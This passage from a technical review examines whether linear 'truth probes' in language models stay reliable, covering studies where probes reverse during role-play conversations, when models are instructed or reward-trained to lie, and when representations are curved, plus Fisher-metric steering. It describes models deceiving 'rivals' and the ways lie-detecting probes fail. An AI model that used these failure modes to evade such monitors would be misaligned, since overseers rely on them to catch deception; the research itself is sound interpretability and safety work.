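Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, kept the probe fixed and changed the conversation. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They appended a yes/no question to the conversation, followed by either "Yes" or "No", and read the activation at the answer, so they could score both answers regardless of which one the model would have given. Their margin is the score of the factual answer minus that of the non-factual one, summed over all questions. A negative margin means the probe has true and false reversed.

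Researchers first fitted a probe to generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones. A direction for ethical judgements reversed in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. So they fitted a new probe to generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the factual answer as factual in both cases. They used the new probe's direction, which was more robust, in their main experiments.

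The truth direction still reversed during two conversations. One was a published dialogue about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

| Questions | Context | Gemma's accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | None | 99.0% | Positive |
| Generic facts | After either conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
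| Consciousness | None | 86.4% | Positive |
| Consciousness | After the consciousness conversation | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% | Positive |
| Chakras | After the chakra conversation | 0% | Negative |

Gemma wrote neither conversation, but a live conversation with it about consciousness had a similar effect. When Gemma processed a script of two models arguing about whether they were conscious, the margin rose and fell depending on which side it was playing. Science-fiction stories changed the margin much less. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly reversed the change.

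The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it did about as well as chance on the consciousness questions even without a conversation, so it could not be used to test the longer dialogues.

The representations of particular claims moved to the other side of the probe's boundary, but the truth direction as a whole does not appear to have rotated. A global reversal would have affected the generic facts too, and the same probe still classified those correctly at the same point in the conversation.

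Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the model represents claims according to the character it is playing. The opposite-day control can't rule this out, because a fact is true for the default assistant with or without the opposite-day prompt. "Factual" and "true according to the current character" could therefore be the same label throughout the training data. The two labels differ when the character believes in chakras, so the probe may be consistently tracking the character's view.

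Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels, was no more robust. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified generic questions with at least 90% accuracy in an empty context. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on generic questions.

Steering could also have opposite effects in different contexts. This test used a direction from the token before the answer, which distinguishes an upcoming "Yes" from an upcoming "No". In an empty context, steering along this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely on chakra questions, while its effect on consciousness questions stayed much the same. This is evidence against the distance claim, because the same straight step can change the output in opposite ways. It is weaker evidence about the factuality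 direction, which comes from a different token.

### Telling a model to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts in which they asked the model to label a statement "True" or "False". They asked for a correct assessment in the truthful prompt and an incorrect one in the deceptive prompt, and specified neither in the neutral prompt.

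The instruction to lie affected some models much more than others. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 98% to 16%. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the instruction and still answered 92% correctly.

Long and colleagues then fitted probes to predict the instructed answer from the activation just before the model gives it. At the best layer for each prompt, Bürger and colleagues' detector predicted it with these accuracies:

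| Model | Truthful prompt | Neutral prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 86% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86% | 86% | 87% |

Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts that answer also predicts the truth if its output is reversed. The high accuracies show that a flat boundary can separate true from false statements fairly well even when the model is told to lie.

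Long and colleagues conclude that a single hyperplane predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts, but they fitted a separate probe for each prompt, so their results don't show whether the direction stays the same. They could have tested this by applying the probe fitted on the truthful prompt to activations from the deceptive one. Its scores would then have followed the truth, the instructed answer or neither.

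They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In Llama, the average features under the truthful and neutral prompts stayed very similar, with a cosine above 0.95, while those under the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. Some features were active almost only under the truthful prompt or almost only under the deceptive one.

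Long and colleagues interpret this as the model's truth axis changing direction. But they averaged over true and false statements together, so the differences mainly reflect which instruction the model has received. A feature that responds to the word "deceptive" could produce the same pattern without any change in how the model represents truth.

### Why honest examples cannot identify a truth probe

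Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the ambiguity behind such results with a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user, either an ally or a rival, asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. In the main version, it replies with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

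On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained to predict the truth therefore has the same labels as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, and ends up with the same weights. Collecting more ally data or testing on held-out ally trials can't show which of the two the probe detects.

On rival trials, the label for the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the label for truth, so a probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is one minus its AUROC for truth. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

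Jayabahu fitted one set of probes to ally trials and another to both ally and rival trials, then tested both sets on held-out rival trials. The table gives their final-layer AUROCs for predicting the truth.

| Model | Behaviour towards rivals | Fitted to ally trials | Fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | Always lies | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | Lies on 94% of trials | 0.019 | 1.000 |
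| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | Gives the same value every time | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | Gives the same value every time | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a flat boundary could still recover the bit perfectly in Gemma, so training had not taught the model to hide the truth or to stop representing it. The results for Llama and Mistral show that a probe fitted to ally trials doesn't have to reverse. Whether it reverses depends on the model's activations and isn't determined by the labels.

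The result also depends on the layer. In the models where the probe reversed at the final layer, a probe fitted only to ally trials ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers. In Gemma, the reversal occurred in the second half of the network.

The prompt in this experiment states the bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt rather than something the model computed. Fitting to both kinds of trial also used about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for ally trials alone. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the extra data may account for some of the improvement. The method also needs labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught lying.

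The direction from both kinds of trial detected truth better but had less influence on the model's answers. In an instructed version of Gemma, Jayabahu steered along each direction at layer 32 and counted how often the model told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. Steering along the direction from ally trials moved this rate between 16% and 93%. Steering along the direction from both kinds of trial moved it only between 37% and 52%.

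### Truth as a product of answer and role

One linear probe can reverse while another stays correct, as in this small example. Let a be +1 if the prescribed answer is 1 and −1 if it is 0. Let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The secret bit is 1 exactly when a and r have the same sign, so it depends on their product, ar. Logicians call this kind of combination an exclusive-or.

| Trial | Secret bit | a | r | ar | Score 4a + ar |
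|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 5 |
| Ally | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −5 |
| Rival | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Rival | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

If the activation contains only a and r, the trials with bit 1 lie at opposite corners of a square, like the lies in the earlier example of "Yes" and "No" replies. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly, and its AUROC over these points is always 0.5.

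If the model gives the product its own dimension, the activation is (2a, r, ar), and a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) reads the bit perfectly with a flat boundary.

A probe fit only to ally trials won't recover those weights. The mean shift between ally trials with bit 1 and those with bit 0 is (4, 0, 2), which points along (2, 0, 1). The resulting probe, whose scores are in the last column of the table, relies mostly on the prescribed answer, so it classifies both ally trials correctly and both rival trials incorrectly. If the product had the larger scale, the same procedure would classify all four correctly. When the probe is fit to all four trials, the answer cancels out of the mean shift and only the product remains. Including negated statements similarly cancels the polarity-sensitive component in Bürger and colleagues' truth subspace.

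The two probes in this example have a cosine of 0.45, although they classify rival trials in opposite ways. In the final layers of four real models, Jayabahu measured cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 between a probe fitted only to ally trials and one fitted to both ally and rival trials. The second probe is therefore not just the first with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1. But this angle doesn't predict whether the ally probe will reverse on rival trials, because the angle was similar in models where that probe kept working.

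It is less clear why a model would give such products their own dimension. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggest that some are useful. For example, combining a claim with the presence of "not" helps determine whether the sentence is true. Others may arise by accident, if the model computes one feature slightly differently whenever another is present. One commenter could read two features with more than 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. Classifying three of the four combinations of the two features correctly gives 75% without a separate dimension for the product, so this result isn't evidence that the model has one.

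### Refitted and frozen probes

Jayabahu also compared a frozen probe with new probes fitted in each context. The same Llama-3.1-8B model received 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe to ally trials under a reference version and applied it unchanged to the other 14, and also fitted a new probe to the ally trials under each version.

On rival trials, the new probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The activations were identical, so the reversal must have come from fitting a different probe rather than from the instructions reversing the model's representation of truth.

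The same problem affects other comparisons between contexts. Long and colleagues fitted new probes for each prompt, and Adarsh and colleagues calculated new truth vectors for each condition, so a difference between two directions may reflect both a change in the model and a change in what the fitting procedure picked up. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their probe fixed throughout a conversation.

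Freezing a probe doesn't guarantee a better measurement, though. Jayabahu took a probe fitted to both allies and rivals in the original game and applied it to a task where the model had to infer the bit. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes fitted to the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. A refitted probe can succeed where a frozen one fails because it can use any flat boundary that works in the new context, not just the original direction.

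### When would a change of context require curvature?

If truth can be read from a for allies and from −a for rivals, a flat boundary separates true from false statements within each context. A single probe for both contexts has to multiply a by r, the variable that distinguishes allies from rivals, so its boundary is curved unless the model already represents that product along its own dimension. A truth direction that changes with context and a curved boundary can therefore describe the same activations. To test whether a curved boundary is necessary, researchers would have to fit linear and nonlinear probes to all the contexts together and compare them on new examples.

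The reversals on opposite day and in the ally–rival game don't require curvature. In each case, a linear probe fitted to both contexts worked, so the original probes were ambiguous. Long and colleagues' results are compatible with either a fixed direction or a moving one. The angles in Adarsh and colleagues' study are more direct evidence that the direction moves, but they concern the difference between two responses, which may differ in more than truth.

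In the conversation results, claims move across a fixed boundary, which fits a linear representation of what the current character holds true. Another direction might track the actual facts throughout the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probe only to generic questions, so they did not test whether a linear probe trained on chakra questions from before and after the conversation could find such a direction.

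Jayabahu's inference task is the only case here where a flat boundary fails even though the information is present. The prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". Some prompts use "more" instead of "fewer", so the bit is the exclusive-or of which queue is longer and which rule applies. At layers 8 and 16 of Gemma-2-9B, linear probes recovered both facts with an AUROC of 1.000, but a linear probe for the bit scored only 0.442 and 0.530. A nonlinear probe could have combined the two facts at those layers. By layer 24, the model had combined them, and a linear probe for the bit reached 1.000.

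## Where have curved representations been found, and what do they cost a linear probe?

A truth direction that changes with context doesn't require a curved representation. The clearest evidence of curvature comes from experiments on numerical averages, weekdays, months, letters and ages. None of these experiments tested truth, but they show what goes wrong when someone treats a curved representation as straight, and whether a linear probe can still read it.

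### Two curves for a set of random numbers

The arc that Sarfati and colleagues found represents a model's belief about a sequence of numbers. They chose Llama-3.2-1B because it has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its output probabilities directly show the average and spread it has inferred. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the distribution that generated the sequence.

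The arc covers different averages at a fixed standard deviation of 100. When Sarfati and colleagues instead fixed the average at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200, they found a second curve at right angles to the first. Similar curves appeared in other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families.

The two curves don't combine by addition. Suppose raising the average from 500 to 600 shifts the activation by one vector, and raising the standard deviation from 100 to 150 shifts it by another. If the activation were a sum of separate parts for the two properties, making both changes would shift it by the sum of the two vectors. Sarfati and colleagues predicted activations for other combinations of average and standard deviation this way, and the predictions were clearly wrong. Features that don't add together aren't linear even in Olah's broader sense.

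Linear probes could tell the averages apart despite the curvature. The classifier had nine sets of weights, one for each average in steps of 50, and predicted the average with the highest score. The weights changed gradually between averages, so the researchers could approximate those for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without further training.

The probes' poor transfer to distant values has also been taken as a sign of curvature, but some of it may come from the threshold. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 has its threshold somewhere between them. Even if the average representations of the values lay along a straight line, 400 and 450 would both fall above that threshold, and the probe would be right only half the time. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would be a better test of whether the direction changes.

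The distortion from straight-line steering is stronger evidence. When Sarfati and colleagues steered along a smooth curve through the intermediate averages instead of a straight line, the standard deviation of the predictions stayed close to 100. Interpolating between the probes' weights also preserved the standard deviation, but only between about 300 and 500.

The model can also predict a wide spread without steering. When a sequence's average jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted average adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Steering in a straight line may therefore put the model into a state resembling ordinary uncertainty, rather than one it never enters on its own.

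### Steering from Monday to Thursday

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* builds on a 2024 finding by Engels and colleagues that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles. The paper uses questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. It averages Llama 3.1 8B's layer-28 activations for each correct answer and draws a smooth curve through the averages.

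They took the square root of each of the model's output probabilities and drew a second curve through the results. Straight-line distance between two sets of square roots is proportional to Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They could then check whether distances between activations matched distances along the output curve.

They also steered the model from one answer to another, either in a straight line or along the activation curve, and summed how far its outputs deviated from the output curve along the way.

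| Task | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, steering along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability through neighbouring answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between non-neighbouring answers. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

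The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they seem. If two curves pass through the same values in the same order at fairly even intervals, lengths along one will be nearly proportional to lengths along the other, even if the curves bend very differently. The steering results and the low correlations for straight-line distance are more informative.

The researchers also picked a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line.

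They describe these methods as three geometries for the same activation space. In each, a small step v from an activation h has length √(vᵀG(h)v), where G(h) is a matrix. Steering then means following the shortest path.

- In the flat geometry, G(h) is the identity matrix I. Every step has its ordinary length, and the shortest path is a straight line.
- In the density geometry, G(h) = I/(αp(h) + β), where p(h) measures how common activations near h are, and α and β are positive constants. Steps through sparsely populated regions are longer, so the shortest path stays near activations that the model normally produces.
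- In the pullback geometry, G(h) = J(h)ᵀgJ(h) + εI. The matrix J(h) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the activation, g measures distance between outputs, and ε is a small constant. A step is long if it changes the outputs a lot.

The density and pullback geometries led to similar paths on these tasks. Park and colleagues' dual steering also takes its geometry from the outputs.

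The distance claim failed most completely in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The activation curve for the car's position folds back on itself, so positions far apart in the valley can have nearby activations. Straight-line distance between activations had a correlation of only 0.06 with distance along the output curve, compared with 0.99 for distance along the activation curve.

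The answers in all these tasks have a known order and appear directly in the model's output. The researchers say they have not tested more abstract concepts, such as refusal and sycophancy.

### Does a distance ratio above 1 refute linearity?

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for curvature in four concepts closer to AI safety: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). The self-awareness questions are the most relevant to truthfulness, because the wrong option can be a false statement by the model about itself, such as that it had scrambled eggs for breakfast.

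Raval and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then reconstruct the activation from it. A small step in the code moves the reconstruction some distance through activation space, and adding up these distances gives the length of a path. The geodesic is the shortest path between two codes. For 500 random pairs of codes per concept, they divided the length of the geodesic by the straight-line distance between the codes. Many of the ratios were well above 1, and they conclude that activation space is not Euclidean.

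However, this ratio can vary without any curvature, because it compares a length in activation space with a length in code space, and the autoencoder may stretch some directions more than others. Suppose it reconstructs the code (z₁, z₂) as the activation (3z₁, z₂), so that the activations fill a flat plane. The codes (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart, but their activations are 3 apart, so the ratio is 3. For the codes (0, 0) and (0, 1), the ratio is 1.

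The method also lengthens paths where several autoencoders disagree, which tends to happen where data are sparse, so an empty region between two clusters could raise the ratio too. *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of distances between personas, can separate stretching from bending because it includes Mahalanobis distance as a baseline.

A better measure of bending would divide the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance between the activations themselves. But even this ratio doesn't show whether points are linearly separable. It is 1.21 for the shorter arc on the clock face and 5.24 for the longer one, and a vertical line separates the ends of both arcs.

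Raval and colleagues also developed a way to steer along curves. They treat each activation as if it had extra entries for products of two or three of its original entries. They find the main directions of variation in this larger space, take a straight step from one class average towards the other, and convert the result back into an approximate activation. This straight step usually corresponds to a curved path in the original space.

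Across two small models and eight behaviours or traits, the curved method had a larger effect than ordinary linear steering in ten of sixteen comparisons and a smaller effect in five, with one tie. In a Llama model, for example, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points and linear steering by 16. For rudeness in the same model, linear steering raised a judge's score by 85.7 points out of 100 and curved steering by 26.1.

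Some of the advantage may come from the strength of the steering rather than the shape of the path. The two methods measure strength in different spaces, so the same setting can produce steps of very different sizes. On the second model, Phi-3.5-mini, linear steering changed each of the four behaviours by at most 2.9 percentage points. At most, the results suggest that curved paths steer some concepts better. The experiments don't test whether a flat boundary can separate the classes.

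### Why a quantity can curve when a label does not

The average activations for a graded quantity can trace a curve, because each level has its own average. A yes-or-no label gives only two averages, and two points always lie on a straight line.

Suppose a model represents low, medium and high confidence as three points, with neighbouring levels 1 apart. If the points lay on a straight line, low and high would be 2 apart. If low and high are only 1.41 apart, the points form a right angle. This can happen when differences level off as values get further apart. For example, a model might easily confuse an age of 20 with 21, but be about equally unlikely to confuse it with 50 or 80. Distances between output distributions level off in the same way, because two distributions that don't overlap are already as different as possible.

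Normalisation can also produce curves. The layers of a Llama model rescale each activation to the same length before processing it, which places the normalised activations on a sphere. A straight line meets a sphere at no more than two points, so three different normalised activations cannot lie on one line.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that any concept that varies smoothly, such as temperature, should have a curved representation. Moving activations along the curves found in the paper smoothly changed the model's descriptions of temperatures and colours.

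Confidence is the graded quantity most closely related to truth. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used linear regression on a Gemma model's activations just after its answer to predict the confidence it would state. At the best layer, the activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, in addition to what the answer's token probabilities explained. The study did not test for curvature, and a successful linear readout doesn't rule it out.

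A linear probe might be more useful if the model represents confidence along a curve. Suppose that, on a clock face, "certainly false" lies at ten o'clock, "unsure" at twelve and "certainly true" at two. A vertical line separates true from false, and a horizontal line just below twelve separates the unsure cases from both kinds of certainty. If the same states lay along a straight line, no single threshold could pick out the unsure cases in the middle.

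Cho and colleagues compared flat and curved boundaries, but their labels had only two values, so their comparisons could not have revealed such a curve.

### How much of an activation is curved?

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a rough way to divide an activation into linear and curved parts. If a model represents a feature as a direction, strengthening the feature moves the activation along that direction, directly away from the origin. If the model represents a feature as a circle around the origin, changing the feature's value moves the activation at right angles to the line from the origin to the activation.

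They therefore estimate an activation's tangent space, the directions it can move in while staying on the manifold. The part of the activation within this space is roughly its linear content, and the perpendicular part is roughly its curved content.

Mackey and colleagues tested the method on a small network that had learned to add numbers modulo 53, using circular representations, and to reconstruct a list of eight numbers, using linear ones. When they kept only the tangent part, the network could still reconstruct the list, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved addition but made reconstruction much worse.

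They then applied the method to three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the content they could interpret was in the tangent part, except on tasks with a known curved geometry. This suggests that curvature is specific to certain kinds of concept rather than a general property of activations. But they measured the content with a linear readout, which may favour linear features.

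### What a linear probe loses on a sphere

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculated how much curvature can reduce a linear probe's performance. Their probes detect social categories, such as whether a sentence refers to a man or a woman, but the calculation would also apply to truth.

Suppose two classes form small clusters around two points on a sphere. The curvature κ of a sphere is one divided by the square of its radius. If the shortest path over the surface between the two points has length r, the straight line through the interior, called the chord, has length

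c = (2/√κ)·sin(√κ·r/2).

For a radius of 1 and a path of 2.09, this gives 1.73, as on the clock face. The chord cannot be longer than the sphere's diameter, 2/√κ. A linear probe's performance depends on the chord, so moving the classes farther apart along the surface eventually stops improving it.

If σ is the standard deviation within each class along the chord, the best linear probe has

AUROC = Φ(c/(√2·σ)).

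On a flat surface, r would replace c. Setting c to the diameter gives the highest AUROC a linear probe can reach on the sphere, Φ(√2/(√κ·σ)).

On a sphere with curvature κ = 4, the radius is 0.5, so classes at opposite poles are 1.57 apart along the surface but 1 apart in a straight line. If each class has a standard deviation of 1, the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.87 if the surface were flat. The difference depends on how wide the clusters are.

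| Standard deviation within each class | AUROC on the sphere | AUROC if flat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Curvature barely reduces a linear probe's accuracy when the clusters are narrow compared with the sphere. Probes that separate simple true and false statements almost perfectly can therefore lose little accuracy to curvature.

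On simulated spheres, the formula predicted AUROC to within 0.013. Hai and Li did not use it to make predictions about language models because they had no estimate of the spread along the chord and their curvature estimates can be off by 20% to 30%.

### Can a nonlinear detector recover the loss?

Hai and Li tested whether a detector that measures distance along the surface could reach the higher, flat value. They simulated spheres with κ = 4 and added ambient noise, which moves points in every direction, including off the surface. They compared a linear probe with a kernel classifier, a small neural network and an ideal detector. The ideal detector was given the exact sphere, moved each point back onto it and measured exact geodesic distances.

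None of these detectors recovered a meaningful part of the loss. Wherever the formula predicted a gap of more than 0.02, the kernel classifier and the neural network did no better than the linear probe. The ideal detector stayed within 0.002 of the linear probe. In one case, it scored 0.934 and the linear probe scored 0.933. According to the paper's abstract, the curvature ceiling is specific to linear probes, but this experiment contradicts that.

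If ambient noise dominates, the classes are round, normally distributed clusters with the same covariance. A flat boundary is then optimal, so even a detector that uses the sphere's geometry can't beat a linear probe. The path between the classes along the sphere's surface is longer than the chord, but the extra length doesn't help identify which class a noisy point came from.

A linear probe also loses nothing if the noise only moves points along the surface. According to Hai and Li's formula for the spread, curvature then multiplies the noise along the chord by cos(√κ·r/2), which shrinks the noise proportionally more than the distance between the clusters. For clusters at ten and two o'clock, the distance falls to 83% of its flat value and the noise along the chord to 50%, so a linear probe would separate them at least as well as it would on a flat surface.

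Curvature is therefore a poor reason to switch to a nonlinear probe when the classes form two tight clusters on a sphere. A nonlinear probe could help much more if one class surrounded the other, as with the two rings, or if true and false statements alternated along a curve.

Hai and Li also compared the probes on six real models and four social categories (gender, race, religion and age). They used sets of 300 sentences, of which 10%, 30% or 100% mentioned the category, making 72 settings in total. The kernel classifier's AUROC was typically 0.068 lower than the linear probe's, and the neural network's was typically 0.015 lower. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, with a largest lead of 0.035. The kernel classifier did not beat it by more than 0.005 in any setting.

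These results reflect the small size of the datasets more than the shape of the representations. With only 300 examples, a flexible classifier easily fits noise. In a third of the settings, every sentence mentioned the category and linear probes were already almost perfect, so a nonlinear probe had little room to improve.

Uninformative examples lowered the probes' scores much more than curvature did. In the mixed sets, sentences that did not mention the category had random labels. Suppose 30% of sentences are informative and a probe classifies those perfectly. If we draw one sentence from each class, the chance that at least one is informative is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and the probe ranks those pairs correctly. It ranks the other 49% of pairs correctly only half the time, by chance. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755, whatever the shape of the boundary. The linear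 probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73. A lie detector would face a similar limit if many of its examples contained no trace of lying, and researchers could easily mistake its low score for evidence of curvature.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared probes on a label close to truth, whether a model's medical answers were correct. A kernel classifier, which can learn a curved boundary, had an AUROC of 0.734, only 0.014 higher than a linear probe's 0.720.

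## What is an information-geometric distance?

Most of the curves in the previous experiments came from fitting a surface to activations. An information-geometric distance is instead based on the model's output, so two activations are close if they lead to similar probabilities for the next token, even if the straight-line distance between them is large.

### Measuring a small step

A language model computes next-token probabilities from its last activation, λ, which it has already normalised. Each token y has a fixed vector γ_y, and its score is λ·γ_y. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

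p(y) = exp(λ·γ_y − A(λ)), where A(λ) = log Σ_y exp(λ·γ_y).

The term A(λ), called the log-normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to one.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution, P, is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

It is zero only if the distributions are identical. It isn't a true distance, because swapping P and Q usually changes the result. For softmax distributions, Park and colleagues rewrite it as

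KL(P_λ‖P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ)·(λ′ − λ).

This is the gap at λ′ between A and the flat surface that touches it at λ. For a small step δ, the gap depends on how sharply A bends:

KL(P_λ‖P_λ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ.

Here H is the Hessian of A, the matrix of its second derivatives. It is the Fisher metric, under which the step δ has length √(δᵀHδ).

The gradient of A is the average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and H is their covariance matrix under the same probabilities. The squared length of a step is therefore the variance of the changes it makes to the tokens' scores. A step that raises every score equally has length zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged, while one that raises the scores of some likely tokens more than others is long.

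### The case of two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Yes", with vector 1, and "No", with vector 0. Then λ is a single number, the probability of "Yes" is p = σ(λ), and H = p(1 − p).

| λ | Probability of "Yes" | Fisher length per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.05 |

To measure a longer step, we divide it into small pieces and add up their lengths. The result is the Fisher–Rao distance, which in this case has the formula

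d = 2 arccos(√(pp′) + √((1 − p)(1 − p′))).

Moving λ from 0 to 1 covers a Fisher–Rao distance of 0.48, but moving it from 5 to 6 covers only 0.06. Both steps have the same Euclidean length. The second covers less Fisher–Rao distance because the probability of "Yes" is already close to 1 at λ = 5 and hardly changes. The infinite line, along which the probability of "Yes" rises from 0 to 1, has a Fisher–Rao length of only π.

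The Fisher–Rao length of a unit step in λ varies along this line, but the line isn't curved. If we label each point with its Fisher–Rao distance from λ = 0, with a minus sign for points to the left, equal steps in the new label have equal lengths. Relabelling keeps the points in order, so a threshold on λ classifies every activation the same way as the corresponding threshold on the new label.

With three or more tokens, the space of all possible distributions is curved. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities have squares that add up to one, so they are the coordinates of a point on a sphere. *Manifold Steering* measured straight lines between such points. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) relates those lines to Fisher–Rao distance, which follows the surface:

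d(P, Q) = 2 arccos Σ_y √(P(y)Q(y)).

If three distributions each assign probability 1 to a different token, any two of them are π apart. The shortest paths between them form a triangle with three right angles, which is impossible on a flat surface.

Another reason to prefer the Fisher metric is Chentsov's theorem, which *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) cites. The theorem shows that the Fisher metric is the only one, up to scale, that is unaffected by changes of description that preserve statistical information. For example, if we split "Yes" into two spellings that the model always uses in the same ratio, all Fisher–Rao distances stay the same. The theorem doesn't show that differences between output distributions are the right measure of differences in meaning or truth.

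### Carrying the metric back to an earlier layer

Truth probes usually read activations well before the last layer. A small change δ in an earlier activation h changes the final activation by about Jδ. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each entry of λ responds to each entry of h. Substituting this into the earlier approximation gives

KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ.

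G is the pullback Fisher metric. Suppose an earlier activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the network computes λ = 2h₁ for the vocabulary "Yes" and "No". Then J = (2, 0). When h₁ = 0, H is 0.25, and G has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. A small step along h₁ keeps its ordinary length. A step along h₂ has length zero, and would even if true and false statements differed only in h₂ and a linear probe separated them perfectly.

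A direction can have zero length because later layers ignore it or because its effects cancel out before reaching the output. If the model's final normalisation divides an activation by its length, a change in length alone has no effect. There may also be more input dimensions than the final activation can preserve. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) applies the metric to a whole prompt's token embeddings, the vectors the model receives as input. In one of the paper's models, a nine-token message has 9,216 input dimensions but the final activation has only 1,024, so at least eight ninths of the input dimensions have zero length at any given point.

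Other directions have almost zero length because the model gives one token a probability near 1, which makes the covariance of the token vectors close to zero. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) warns that Fisher distance is then a poor guide to meaning, and suggests adding a small multiple of the Euclidean metric.

The squared length of a small step δ is the variance of the score changes Jδ. Automatic differentiation can compute these changes in a single pass, so researchers don't need to write out J or G. Measuring a longer path means repeating this calculation at many points along it. Finding the shortest path is harder because it requires searching over possible paths. A common shortcut is to measure the straight path between two activations with G. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves that this length is never less than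 the Fisher–Rao distance between the two output distributions.

### Counting later tokens

The metric described so far covers only the next token. Two activations might both make the model begin its reply with "The" and then lead it to different answers. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the KL divergence for a whole sequence as

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[Σ_t KL(P(·|y_<t)‖Q(·|y_<t))],

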